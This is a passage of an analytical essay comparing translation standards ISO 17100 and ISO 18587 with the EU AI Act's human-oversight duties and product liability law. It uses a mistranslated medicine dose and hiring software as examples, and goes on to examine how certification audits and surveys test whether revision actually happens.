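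The client should also learn from the agreement that a machine wrote the draft. ISO 18587 requires the TSP to consult the client about a text's suitability for MT, but only where appropriate. ISO 17100 gives some indirect protection because it excludes post-editing, so a TSP that post-edits a whole leaflet and sells it as an ISO 17100 translation is making a false claim. But clients have to ask if they want to know whether a translator accepted an MT engine's suggestions in a CAT tool.

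### Fixing the error and fixing its cause

ISO 17100 distinguishes a correction, which fixes the error, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. For the leaflet, the correction is to change the 6 to an 8 in both the text and the translation memory. The corrective action starts with an investigation. ISO 18587 defines neither term, though it has a clause on feedback.

An investigation's findings depend on how far back it traces the error. If it stops at the post-editor, the TSP will probably issue a warning or hire someone else next time. If it examines why a competent person missed the number, it might find that the previous 900 sentences contained no serious error. If it examines why the engine turned an 8 into a 6, the TSP will have few options. The TSP can add a program that compares digits or switch engines, but it can't repair an engine it rents.

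### Why the maker of the system has no duties

The maker of the machine translation engine has no duties under ISO 18587, because ISO thought the technology was changing too fast to standardise and that developers might ignore a standard.

This is convincing for the inner workings of the systems, since detailed rules for the engines of 2017 would be of little use for large language models. The worry about being ignored was also realistic, because developers have little reason to want a certificate their customers never ask for. But a standard could have required developers to warn customers before a new version goes live, or to answer reports of errors, and neither duty would go out of date when the technology changed.

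Leaving the developer out is also inefficient. Suppose an engine miscopies one number in 10,000 and its customers translate texts containing 10 million numbers a year, which results in 1,000 errors. Post-editors who catch nine out of ten would have to check all 10 million numbers and would still miss 100 errors. The developer might prevent most of the 1,000 errors with a single fix. The EU AI Act, by contrast, does place duties on the developers of high-risk systems.

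### Who compensates the patient?

A translation service provider can follow every clause of a standard and still owe damages for a bad translation. A court might treat the standard as evidence of what a careful provider does, but national law determines how much weight that evidence carries.

The patient has no contract with the TSP and probably doesn't know it exists. The obvious party to sue is the medicine's manufacturer. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault. Courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions when deciding whether it is defective, so one wrong digit in the leaflet could make a medicine defective even if the tablets have nothing wrong with them. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the patient on the grounds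 that the TSP made a mistake too.

The manufacturer could then try to recover its loss from the TSP under their contract, and the TSP could try to recover it from a freelance post-editor. ISO 17100 does not rule out a claim against the freelancer, because clause 3.1.2 is about conformity. A TSP can take full responsibility towards its client and still have its freelancers sign an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the TSP's losses. Whether a court would enforce that promise again depends on national law.

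Freelancers can buy professional indemnity insurance against such claims. Markel UK's *Translator and interpreter insurance*, an insurer's sales page, offers cover from £5 a month and describes the typical claim as negligence over a mistake that costs a client money. The Chartered Institute of Linguists' *Professional Indemnity Insurance* warns that its general guidance is less useful to translators outside the UK because the law differs. A post-editor should check that the policy covers post-editing and that its limit is high enough for any indemnity they have signed. Insurance makes it more likely that a client is compensated, but the post-editor who pays the premium has little influence over how often the translation engine makes mistakes.

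### Does product liability reach the translation engine?

The new directive makes it easier, at least in principle, to sue the developer of an engine. It counts software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market after that date, although a substantial modification can bring an older engine under the new rules.

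One obstacle is that the directive does not treat information as a product, and a wrong sentence is arguably information. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in the *Krone* case. A newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. Mantrov's *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* summarises the ruling as saying that harmful contents do not make the newspaper itself a defective product. A translation engine is not quite like a newspaper, because the program itself produced the wrong number. According to the directive's recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". I expect lawyers to argue about this for some time.

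Services are also outside the directive. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) tentatively suggests asking whether a company offers software as a tool for end users or uses it to deliver a service. On that test, a translation app on the patient's phone would be a product, while a TSP that delivers a finished leaflet would be providing a service. The developer of the engine behind that service could still be liable. A TSP that built its own engine might also be liable, as the software's manufacturer, if the Court extends an earlier ruling. That case involved a defective liquid that one hospital produced and another hospital, run by the same municipality, used in treating a patient.

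The patient would also have to show that the engine was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The developer would probably reply that it sold raw output for a qualified person to correct. But according to the recitals, a warning does not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes a machine operator's lapses in concentration. A post-editor's lapse after 900 good sentences seems just as foreseeable.

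The European Law Institute expects causation to be harder to prove where software only prompted a person to make the decision that led to the harm. The developer could argue that this happened when the post-editor approved the sentence. If the patient still proves causation, the post-editor's part in the error doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer can only try to recover part of the money from others under national law.

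The printed leaflet doesn't show whether the engine produced the 6 or the post-editor mistyped it. The raw output would, but the TSP may have the only copy. The directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence, but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the TSP deletes the raw output after delivery, it may destroy the only proof that the post-editor did not introduce the error.

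The directive will not matter much for most commercial translation. It compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use purely for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. It excludes pure economic loss. If a mistranslated price costs a company €50,000, the company has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

### The post-editor as a crumple zone

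Whatever the law decides, people will probably blame the post-editor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be held responsible despite having had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of the examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. The French investigators described several causes, including how the aircraft's systems gave feedback to the crew. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other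 planes.

Elish also argues that certification helped direct the blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certified system has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot can be at fault. ISO 18587 has much the same structure, because only the TSP and its people can violate it, however bad the machine output is.

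The comparison is weaker on control. The Air France pilots had a little over four minutes, amid alarms and contradictory signals. A post-editor can reread a sentence, look up a word or discard the machine's version entirely. It is fair to hold a post-editor responsible if they have a whole day for a 150-sentence leaflet and never check the dosage line against the German. But a post-editor who works for an agency may not choose the engine or the deadline, and may have been told to concentrate on the sentences that a program rated as poor. The concept fits better when the post-editor has less control over these conditions.

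Blame also depends on what the operator could see. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians could not have known better, and the manufacturer took the blame. A post-editor is in a worse position because the German 8 and the English 6 were both on the screen, and the mistake will seem inexcusable to anyone who later looks at just those two lines.

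Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's.

The best argument for naming a responsible person is that it gives a client with a complaint one party to deal with, as clause 3.1.2 does. If the developer, the agency, the project manager and the post-editor shared responsibility, the client could spend years finding out who owes what.

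That is a good reason to name someone, but it doesn't have to be the post-editor. The TSP usually chooses the engine, the deadline and the post-editor, and it can spread the cost of a rare expensive mistake over many jobs. ISO 18587 allows a single freelance post-editor to be the TSP, which is reasonable if that person deals with the client directly and makes those choices. A freelancer who logs into an agency's system and corrects whatever appears there makes none of those choices. If the agency has that freelancer sign an indemnity, the person who had the least say in how the work was done pays for the error.

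## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

ISO 18587 regulates the people who correct machine output, but not the company that built the MT engine. In contrast, the EU AI Act's main clause on human oversight, Article 14, binds the provider, the party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A much shorter clause, Article 26(2), binds the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally. If these clauses covered an ordinary translation job, the maker of the MT engine would be the provider, the translation agency the deployer and the post-editor the overseer.

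The EU AI Act's human oversight requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Nobody has to comply with them until 2 December 2027, when they begin to apply to the first of these systems.

### What the provider must make possible

Software that scores job applications is a typical high-risk system. Suppose a company receives 400 applications, the software recommends 40 for interview, and a recruiter oversees the result. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows what the software's maker would have to do for the recruiter.

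Paragraph 1 requires a design, including suitable interface tools, that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. A bare list of 40 names would probably not be enough, since the recruiter couldn't see whom the software had rejected or why. The article contains no measure of effective oversight, even though "effectively" sounds like a required result. ISO 18587 likewise contains no measure of "comparable" quality.

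Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies especially to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore a last safeguard after several that the provider must supply, whereas a post-editor under ISO 18587 has no such earlier safeguards to rely on.

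Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could make the software display the main reasons for each low score, or could tell the company in the instructions to have someone read a sample of the rejected applications. Either way, the provider must choose the measures before the system goes on sale.

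Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that the software handles foreign diplomas badly.
- They must be able to stay aware of their own possible automation bias.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a percentile, a probability or an arbitrary number of points.
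- They must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, for instance by inviting a candidate whom the software ranked 300th.
- They must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

This list is sensible because oversight is meaningful only if overseers can notice a wrong output and change what happens. The first three abilities help them notice the error, and the last two help them act on it.

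But paragraph 4 only requires the provider to make these things possible. It does not require the recruiter to open any rejected applications. ISO 17100 requires a second person to revise every translation, whereas a company could comply with Article 14 by having one person monitor the software's overall performance, if that counts as effective oversight.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 is the exception and the part of the Act that most resembles a translation standard. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

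If a casino's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned gamblers, two people have to confirm the match before the casino turns the visitor away. According to Recital 73 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs can be enough.

Here the machine does not count as one of the two readers, which is stricter than ISO 18587 seems to be, since a post-edited text may have only one human reader. The word "separately" also matters, because a second person who sees only "confirmed by colleague" and clicks the same button adds very little.

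A large exception to the two-person rule covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum whenever EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A police force or border agency may well have trouble finding two qualified people at night. But a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained, so the exception may remove the second person where an error would do the most harm.

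The exception lifts only the two-person rule, so the rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 26(10) also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded material. Police generally need authorisation within 48 hours when they use this kind of matching to search for a particular suspect.

### One sentence about the people

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) tested the Commission's proposal against the circumstances of public services and found that it put little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. The adopted Act still has little about them. Paragraph 2 of Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is a single sentence requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

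The Act doesn't specify what qualifications an overseer needs. ISO 17100, by contrast, requires a reviser to have six competences, a degree or years of paid work, and experience in the subject. A recruiter overseeing AI software could have a doctorate in psychology or a half-day course on the software, and the company would have to justify its choice.

Still, the sentence includes authority and support, which are missing from the competences in the translation standards. A recruiter who needs a manager's signature for every override lacks authority, even if the override button works. The Act doesn't define "support", but it could reasonably include enough time to do the job.

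The company largely decides how much time the recruiter gets. Under Article 26(3), the duty to assign qualified people leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. But Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, so the company must arrange for someone to read a sample of rejected applications if the instructions call for it.

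Under Article 26(5), if the company has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. ISO 18587 does not oblige the maker of a translation engine to consider such reports.

### Automation bias as a legal duty

The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias is unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier provision in EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The requirement was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history does little to explain why the Act names only this bias. An obvious omission is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A recruiter with that tendency might repeatedly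 reject good recommendations.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for dividing the responsibility unevenly. Overseers may rely too much on a system because they are tired, overworked or poorly trained, because nobody holds them accountable for the outcome, or because of how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls most of the working conditions, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the focus on providers to European product safety law, which traditionally regulates whoever supplies the product.

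The provider of the hiring software might add a line to the manual warning that people tend to agree with the scores. The company might then give the recruiter 20 minutes to check 400 applications, which is three seconds each. The recruiter would be aware of automation bias but have no time to counteract it.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as only a notification requirement. They argue that notification is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also infer a duty for deployers from Article 26(2), because the training that is "necessary" should depend on what is important under Article 14. That reading is plausible, but it depends heavily on the word "necessary", and no court has yet ruled on it.

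A provider that wants to protect itself could also err in the other direction and attach a doubt to every score, which would encourage the recruiter to override good recommendations. These mistakes would do little harm to the provider, but they would hurt the company and the candidates who lose an interview.

Enforcement is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider that breaches Article 14 faces a substantial fine, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed to raise awareness effectively. But one bad decision rarely proves bias. If the recruiter interviews an unsuitable candidate whom the software recommended, they may have trusted the score too much, or read the whole application and independently made the same mistake. Establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, often in an experiment,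 and re-enacting a company's hiring process for a court would be slow and expensive.

They conclude that the practical approach is for experts to review the conditions of oversight, such as what the overseers were told about automation bias and how quickly they made decisions. A pace of three seconds per application would be hard to defend, even if nobody could show which decisions were biased. Such a review depends on records, which could be gone by the time a rejected applicant sues, because deployers only have to keep the system's automatic logs for six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

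A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues. A provider treats a hiring system as fair if it selects minority groups at no less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But the overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. Nobody can prove that the overseer was wrong to accept the system's output if people can't agree whether that output was wrong.

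Translation is an easier case because comparing the two texts can often confirm a serious mistake, though it can't settle questions of style. The leaflet's German source has an 8 and the English has a 6, so anyone who reads both languages can confirm that the post-editor approved an error. If prescribed review works poorly in translation, it would be surprising if it worked better where the right answer is in dispute.

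The General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the score was decisive for the final decision, even though a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a decision could still count as automated under the regulation when provider and deployer have met all their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

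### When the duties begin

The original Act would have applied these clauses to the hiring software from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date, without changing the text of either article:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or asylum | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
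| AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble blames late standards and guidance, and national authorities that were not yet in place.

A system put on the market before its new date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. Hiring software that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold in the same form for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, but that depends largely on what counts as a significant change.

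The Commission can also limit the application of Article 14 and other articles to products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's requirements, but the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Where translation falls

A machine translation engine that translates patient leaflets is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, even though a mistranslated dose could hurt someone. Annex III does not list commercial translation, and an engine in a translator's office is not a safety component of the medicine.

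The agency has some duties as the deployer of an ordinary AI system. Article 4, which already applies, requires it to support the "AI literacy" of the people who use the engine on its behalf. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty and added that companies need not guarantee any specific level of literacy. Article 50(4) has rules on disclosing AI-generated text, which can affect some published translations.

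The requirements are less simple when translation is part of a high-risk activity. Suppose an asylum office uses an MT engine to translate a French letter in which an applicant describes being arrested on "12 mars", and the engine translates the date as "12 May". In the interview, the applicant gives the correct date, 12 March. A caseworker who can't read French sees two different dates and doubts the applicant's story.

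Annex III covers asylum, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that only perform a preparatory task. Recital 53 gives the translation of initial documents as an example, on the grounds that the output of such a system has very little impact on the assessment that follows.

This is reasonable if the office only wants to find out what the letter is about and which caseworker should handle it. It is much less convincing if the office uses the translation as evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise a neighbouring exemption, for systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions, arguing that people can rely too much even on a supporting tool. The caseworker's problem is worse than automation bias, because they could be aware of the risk and still have no way to check the translation against the French.

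Article 14 also does not apply to exempt systems, so the provider does not have to warn about wrong dates or design the system for oversight. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and needs no prior approval from an authority, but it must document its assessment and show it to authorities on request. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address automation bias in that assessment. Providers of translation systems might also have to explain who will compare the translation with the original.

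Final guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk could settle some of this, but only a draft was available in autumn 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the guidelines will not be binding even when final. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

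Law firms' summaries of the draft suggest that the exemption is fairly limited. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the exemptions need to be interpreted narrowly. According to Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory, and one that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that translated the applicant's letter and also flagged the conflicting dates as a sign of dishonesty would therefore probably not qualify. An asylum office also could not avoid the rules just by hiring a post-editor. Freshfields says that human involvement alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, although it can support the argument that the system's role is limited.

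Under the draft, a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot based on a large language model, counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A system advertised for everything could therefore be high-risk while one sold only for translation is exempt, even if both produce the same translation of the letter.

Deployers can also change a system's status. If the asylum office turned its translation tool into a system for assessing applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of Article 14. Under the 2026 regulation, the original provider would have to supply documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many makers of translation engines will presumably include this prohibition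 in their terms.

### The Act and the standards side by side

The table compares the two translation standards now in force with the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| | ISO 17100 (2015) | ISO 18587 (2017) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A reviser who is not the translator | The post-editor, apparently alone | People the deployer chooses; at least two for a remote biometric match, with exceptions |
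| What qualifies them? | A translator's competences and qualifications, plus experience in the domain | Six competences, and a degree, experience or both | "Necessary" competence, training, authority and support |
| How deep does the review go? | The reviser compares the translation with its source | The post-editor checks the output's accuracy and corrects it | Oversight must be effective, but nobody has to examine every output, except under the two-person rule |
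| Who answers for it? | The TSP, including for its subcontractors' conformity | The TSP that claims conformity | The provider for the design, the deployer for its people and its use of the system |
| What does the system's maker owe? | Nothing | Nothing | A design that people can oversee, instructions, technical documentation and logging |
| What evidence is kept? | Proof of qualifications, records of continuing competence and the reviser's report on corrections | Proof of post-editors' qualifications | The provider's technical documentation, and logs that the deployer keeps for at least six months |

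The post-editing standards set detailed requirements for the reviewer but none for the machine translation system. The Act instead has detailed rules for the AI system and its documentation, and only one general sentence about the qualifications of the people who oversee it.

As a result, a translation service provider can show an auditor the post-editor's diploma after an error but might have no record of what the machine produced. The deployer of a high-risk system should have the machine's logs, but they don't necessarily record whether anyone looked at the output. The exception is again remote biometric identification, where Article 12 of the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified a match.

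If rules like the Act's applied to the leaflet, the engine's maker would have to tell the agency about known weaknesses, perhaps including miscopied numbers, and might add a warning that appears when the digits in the two texts differ. That could prevent more errors than requiring a second diploma would. But if the warning failed, those rules would not require anyone to compare the dosage line with the German text, whereas ISO 18587 requires a person to check the translation's accuracy.

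### The case for leaving the detail to standards

The Act has good reason to be vague about human overseers. ISO 17100 covers a single trade, in which a degree in translation is a meaningful qualification. The Act covers hiring, exams, credit, border control and medical devices, and no list of degrees would suit them all. A fixed number of minutes per decision would be equally arbitrary. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that prescribing specific measures in advance would miss important context. They even consider the mention of automation bias too specific for such a broad law, because other biases may matter more in some settings.

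EU product law usually handles this with harmonised European standards. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to conform with the law. Standards can be more technical than a law and are easier to revise. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard on human oversight to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would oblige providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with new findings. The standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry interests may capture standard-setting and that the research is still uncertain.

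The defence would be stronger if the standards were finished. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the others, including a draft on human oversight. Until that draft is final, companies have to rely on the Act's general wording and on guidance such as that of Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, whose guideline on Article 14 runs to more than 30 pages.

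A harmonised standard might also leave Article 26(2), the clause about people, as vague as it is now. The presumption of conformity described in the briefing applies to high-risk systems, and the training and authority a company gives its recruiter are not properties of the software. The Commission may have to provide the detail instead. The 2026 regulation requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26, among other provisions, but sets no deadline.

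## Does certification show that the review took place?

A client that buys a translation into a language none of its staff can read can't tell whether a reviser compared it with the source. ISO doesn't check this either, because it only writes the standards. Separate certification bodies audit translation service providers (TSPs) for a fee and issue the certificates. A certificate is decent evidence that a TSP has a revision procedure, weaker evidence that the TSP follows it on every job, and very weak evidence that its revisers catch the errors.

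### What the auditor inspects

Austrian Standards' *Certification Scheme S06* (2020) covers ISO 17100, ISO 18587 and a separate standard for legal translation. To apply, a translation service provider (TSP) describes its structure and processes and gives the average number of translators it uses. *Qualitätssicherung* (Schnierer, 2019), a study of revision in Austrian translation companies, reports that the TSP also has to declare how its way of working meets the standard.

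The audit comes next, either on site or by video. The auditor interviews the head of the company, project managers, and translators or post-editors, including freelancers. The auditor also examines the written procedures, the records of past jobs, the database of translators and post-editors, and the software.

If the audit finds a minor problem, the TSP has eight weeks to fix it. If it finds a major one, which could make the service less usable or put clients at risk, some or all of the audit must be repeated. Sending out patient leaflets that no reviser has seen ought to count as major. The auditor then makes a recommendation, and the certification body decides.

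The certificate lasts six years, with a surveillance audit every two years. At each one, the auditor checks samples of translation jobs and translators' competences, and follows up on earlier problems.

The scheme doesn't require the auditor to compare a translation with its source, or even to know the two languages. "Sample checking of translation jobs" could include reading the texts, and an auditor who knows German might well do so, but checking only the paperwork would also satisfy the scheme. QMS's *Product Checklist ISO 17100* (2021), from a British certifier, likewise calls for a list of who does which job and dated training records.

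Suppose the auditor picks the leaflet with the wrong dose. The file names a qualified translator and a qualified reviser, and it contains the reviser's report, which lists corrections to two commas and one term. The file is in order, but the leaflet still tells patients to take a tablet every 6 hours. The file would look the same whether the reviser had compared all 150 sentences or only 12. A report with no corrections could mean that the translation was flawless or that the reviser never opened it.

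Sampling is a further weakness, because the scheme doesn't set a sample size. If a TSP skips revision on one job in ten, an auditor who picks ten jobs at random has a 35 percent chance of seeing only revised ones. With 30 jobs, the chance falls to about 4 percent. These figures assume that the auditor chooses the jobs, but the scheme doesn't specify who does.

Still, a TSP that never revised anything would find it hard to pass an audit. It would have to invent revisers for hundreds of jobs and hope that the freelancers confirmed its account in their interviews. A TSP is more likely to revise most of its work but deliver some jobs unrevised when it is busy.

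### Shorter certificates and self-declaration

Certifiers differ in how often they return to check a company. The German company DEKRA issues certificates for up to three years and audits annually. The British certifier ISO Quality Services issues certificates that last 12 months, according to its sales page, *ISO 17100 Translation Services Management System*.

More frequent visits don't necessarily mean a stricter audit. ISO Quality Services offers to complete the whole process in as little as eight weeks. It writes the client's manual and then carries out the certification audit. The firm recommends buying a copy of ISO 17100 but doesn't require it, so a company could be certified to a standard that nobody there has read. According to the firm's page, UKAS, the British body that accredits certifiers, does not currently offer accreditation for ISO 17100.

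Self-declaration is even weaker evidence of review than certification. At the German registrar DIN CERTCO, a TSP submits a statement that it conforms to ISO 17100 and receives a registration number and the right to use a mark. The registration does not expire as long as the TSP keeps to the conditions. Schnierer quotes the registrar's clarification that this is not certification by an independent third party. A client who sees the mark on a website may not know this.

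What a certificate covers also depends on the edition of the standard. Austrian Standards gives certificate holders 12 months to adapt when a standard changes. McNab, the chief executive of the Association of Translation Companies, writes that the next ISO 17100 will include the current requirements of ISO 18587. If it does, a certificate for human translation might also cover post-edited machine output, and clients who want to know which they are buying would have to ask.

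### The United Nations in 2017

The comparison by Barros, the senior reviser at the UN, shows how little an overall compliance score can reveal about revision. Seven of the eight language services in New York took part, and Barros interviewed one person from each about working processes, from translation and revision to client feedback. Barros also drew on official procedures and personal observation. The UN fully met 47.5 percent of the requirements of ISO 17100, partly met another 47.5 percent and did not meet the remaining 5 percent.

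The 5 percent were two requirements, which implies a total of about 40. Both were about project managers verifying the finished job against its specifications. The UN partly met about 19 others. One of these was the rule that a second person must revise every translation, which the UN followed only for the work of junior translators.

Most of the other partial results came from the division of labour. ISO 17100 expects project managers to deal with clients and prepare jobs, whereas at the UN another section did much of this. The UN also lost marks for having stricter rules on translators' qualifications than the standard, because it did not accept experience without a degree for in-house staff. A translation that no second linguist had compared with its source counted about as much as a query handled by a different office from the one the standard expects, although a reader who wants to know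 about errors would weight the two very differently.

Barros suspected that the UN used proofreading to make up for some of the missing revision. Proofreading would help catch typing errors, but rarely a wrong dose. The UN used revision mainly to train junior staff, so extending it to all translations would have meant rethinking its purpose. This was the UN's practice in 2017, and it may have changed since.

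Barros also wrote to nine certified translation companies, and three replied. All three said that certification had not dramatically changed their working processes, and some said that mostly the documentation had changed. But the companies also named the compulsory revision of every translation as one of the most challenging changes, which suggests that not all of them had been doing it before. Rating freelancers also took a lot of time, particularly for agencies that use thousands of them.

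Three companies that volunteered to talk about their certificates are not a fair sample. Still, it is useful to hear from certified companies that the revision rule was a burden, because a rule that required no extra work would probably not have changed what they did.

### Do companies revise everything?

Surveys of translation companies give a better idea of how common revision is, though they depend on what the companies choose to report.

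*Revising Translations* (Rasmussen and Schjoldager, 2011) reports a 2007 survey answered by 24 of 33 eligible Danish companies. Fifteen of the 24 said someone other than the translator revised more than 90 percent of their translations. Of the 22 that answered a question about comparison with the source, 15 put the share compared above 90 percent.

Those answers looked less impressive after the researchers went back to five of the larger companies in 2009 and interviewed 13 people. In the three companies that had reported 90 to 100 percent, the figure applied mainly to translations by their own staff. Some freelance work went to clients without in-house revision, for instance because nobody in the office knew the language. Revisers also rarely compared the full translation with the source. They usually read the translation first and then checked it more or less thoroughly against the source.

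None of these five companies had a certificate under EN 15038, the predecessor of ISO 17100, and none planned to apply. Several interviewees thought the standard too vague to be useful. One pointed out that requiring two people doesn't help if both are unsuitable. Another said clients were satisfied to know that the company followed the standard's recommendations, as it advertised on its website. If clients accept a company's word, the company has little reason to pay an auditor to confirm it.

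In the Austrian data reported in Schnierer's *Revision and quality standards* (2021), two-thirds of the certified companies revised every translation, compared with almost three-quarters of the uncertified companies that claimed to follow EN 15038.

The comparison doesn't show that certification is useless or harmful, because the groups were too small to tell which revises more. According to the longer study, Schnierer surveyed 31 companies in spring 2015. Only six had certificates, and another 13 said they followed the standard without one. Two-thirds of six is four companies, so a different answer from one certified company would have put the certified group ahead.

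Two companies kept their certificates while telling a researcher that they didn't revise everything. Their auditors may have missed this or may have accepted it. The revision clause in EN 15038 contained the words "depending on the project requirements", which a company could take as permission to skip the step. ISO 17100 dropped those words, which Schnierer thinks settled the matter. A survey of companies certified under the newer standard could show whether the clearer wording made a difference.

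Across the whole sample, 22 of the 31 companies said they revised every translation. The other nine could give more than one reason for not revising some translations. Six named the translator's competence and five the type of text, while fewer named the client's wishes, deadlines or budgets. Like the UN, these companies judged that a good translator doesn't always need a second reader.

Inconsistent terminology makes both surveys and audits harder. The Austrian companies used nine terms for checking somebody else's translation, and 18 of the 31 called the person who did it a proofreader. In ISO 17100, proofreading is an optional step before printing. An auditor who finds "proofreading completed" in a job record therefore has to ask whether anyone looked at the source text. In most of these companies someone probably did, since only three said they usually read the translation without the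 source text.

Schnierer also interviewed five people in 2016, none of whom had a certificate, and warns that they may have described their habits too favourably because they were no longer anonymous. That risk is greater in an audit, where the company could lose its certificate.

### What happens with other management standards

Translation is a small trade, and researchers have studied certification much more closely in other fields. Some of the best-known work concerns environmental rules and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

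In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish management-based rules, which require firms to plan and manage their own risks, from rules that prescribe particular actions or technologies and rules that set results. They argue that management-based rules are most useful where firms differ a great deal and results are hard to measure. Both conditions hold in translation, where a TSP may be one freelancer or an agency with thousands, and where counting errors takes a person who knows both languages. But they also warn that a regulator that struggles to set standards for results may struggle to recognise good management too.

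ISO 17100 mixes these types. It requires a process for handling clients' comments, which is a management rule that an auditor can check by reading the process and a few of the comments. It also prescribes an action by requiring that every translation be revised. The revision often takes place months before the audit and leaves little trace if the reviser changes nothing.

Firms may also adopt a standard on paper without changing much of what they do, which researchers call symbolic or ceremonial compliance. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that all held ISO 9000 certificates. How well the firms implemented the standard depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected from them. This is a problem for translation because customers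 who can't read the translation are poorly placed to monitor the firm that produced it.

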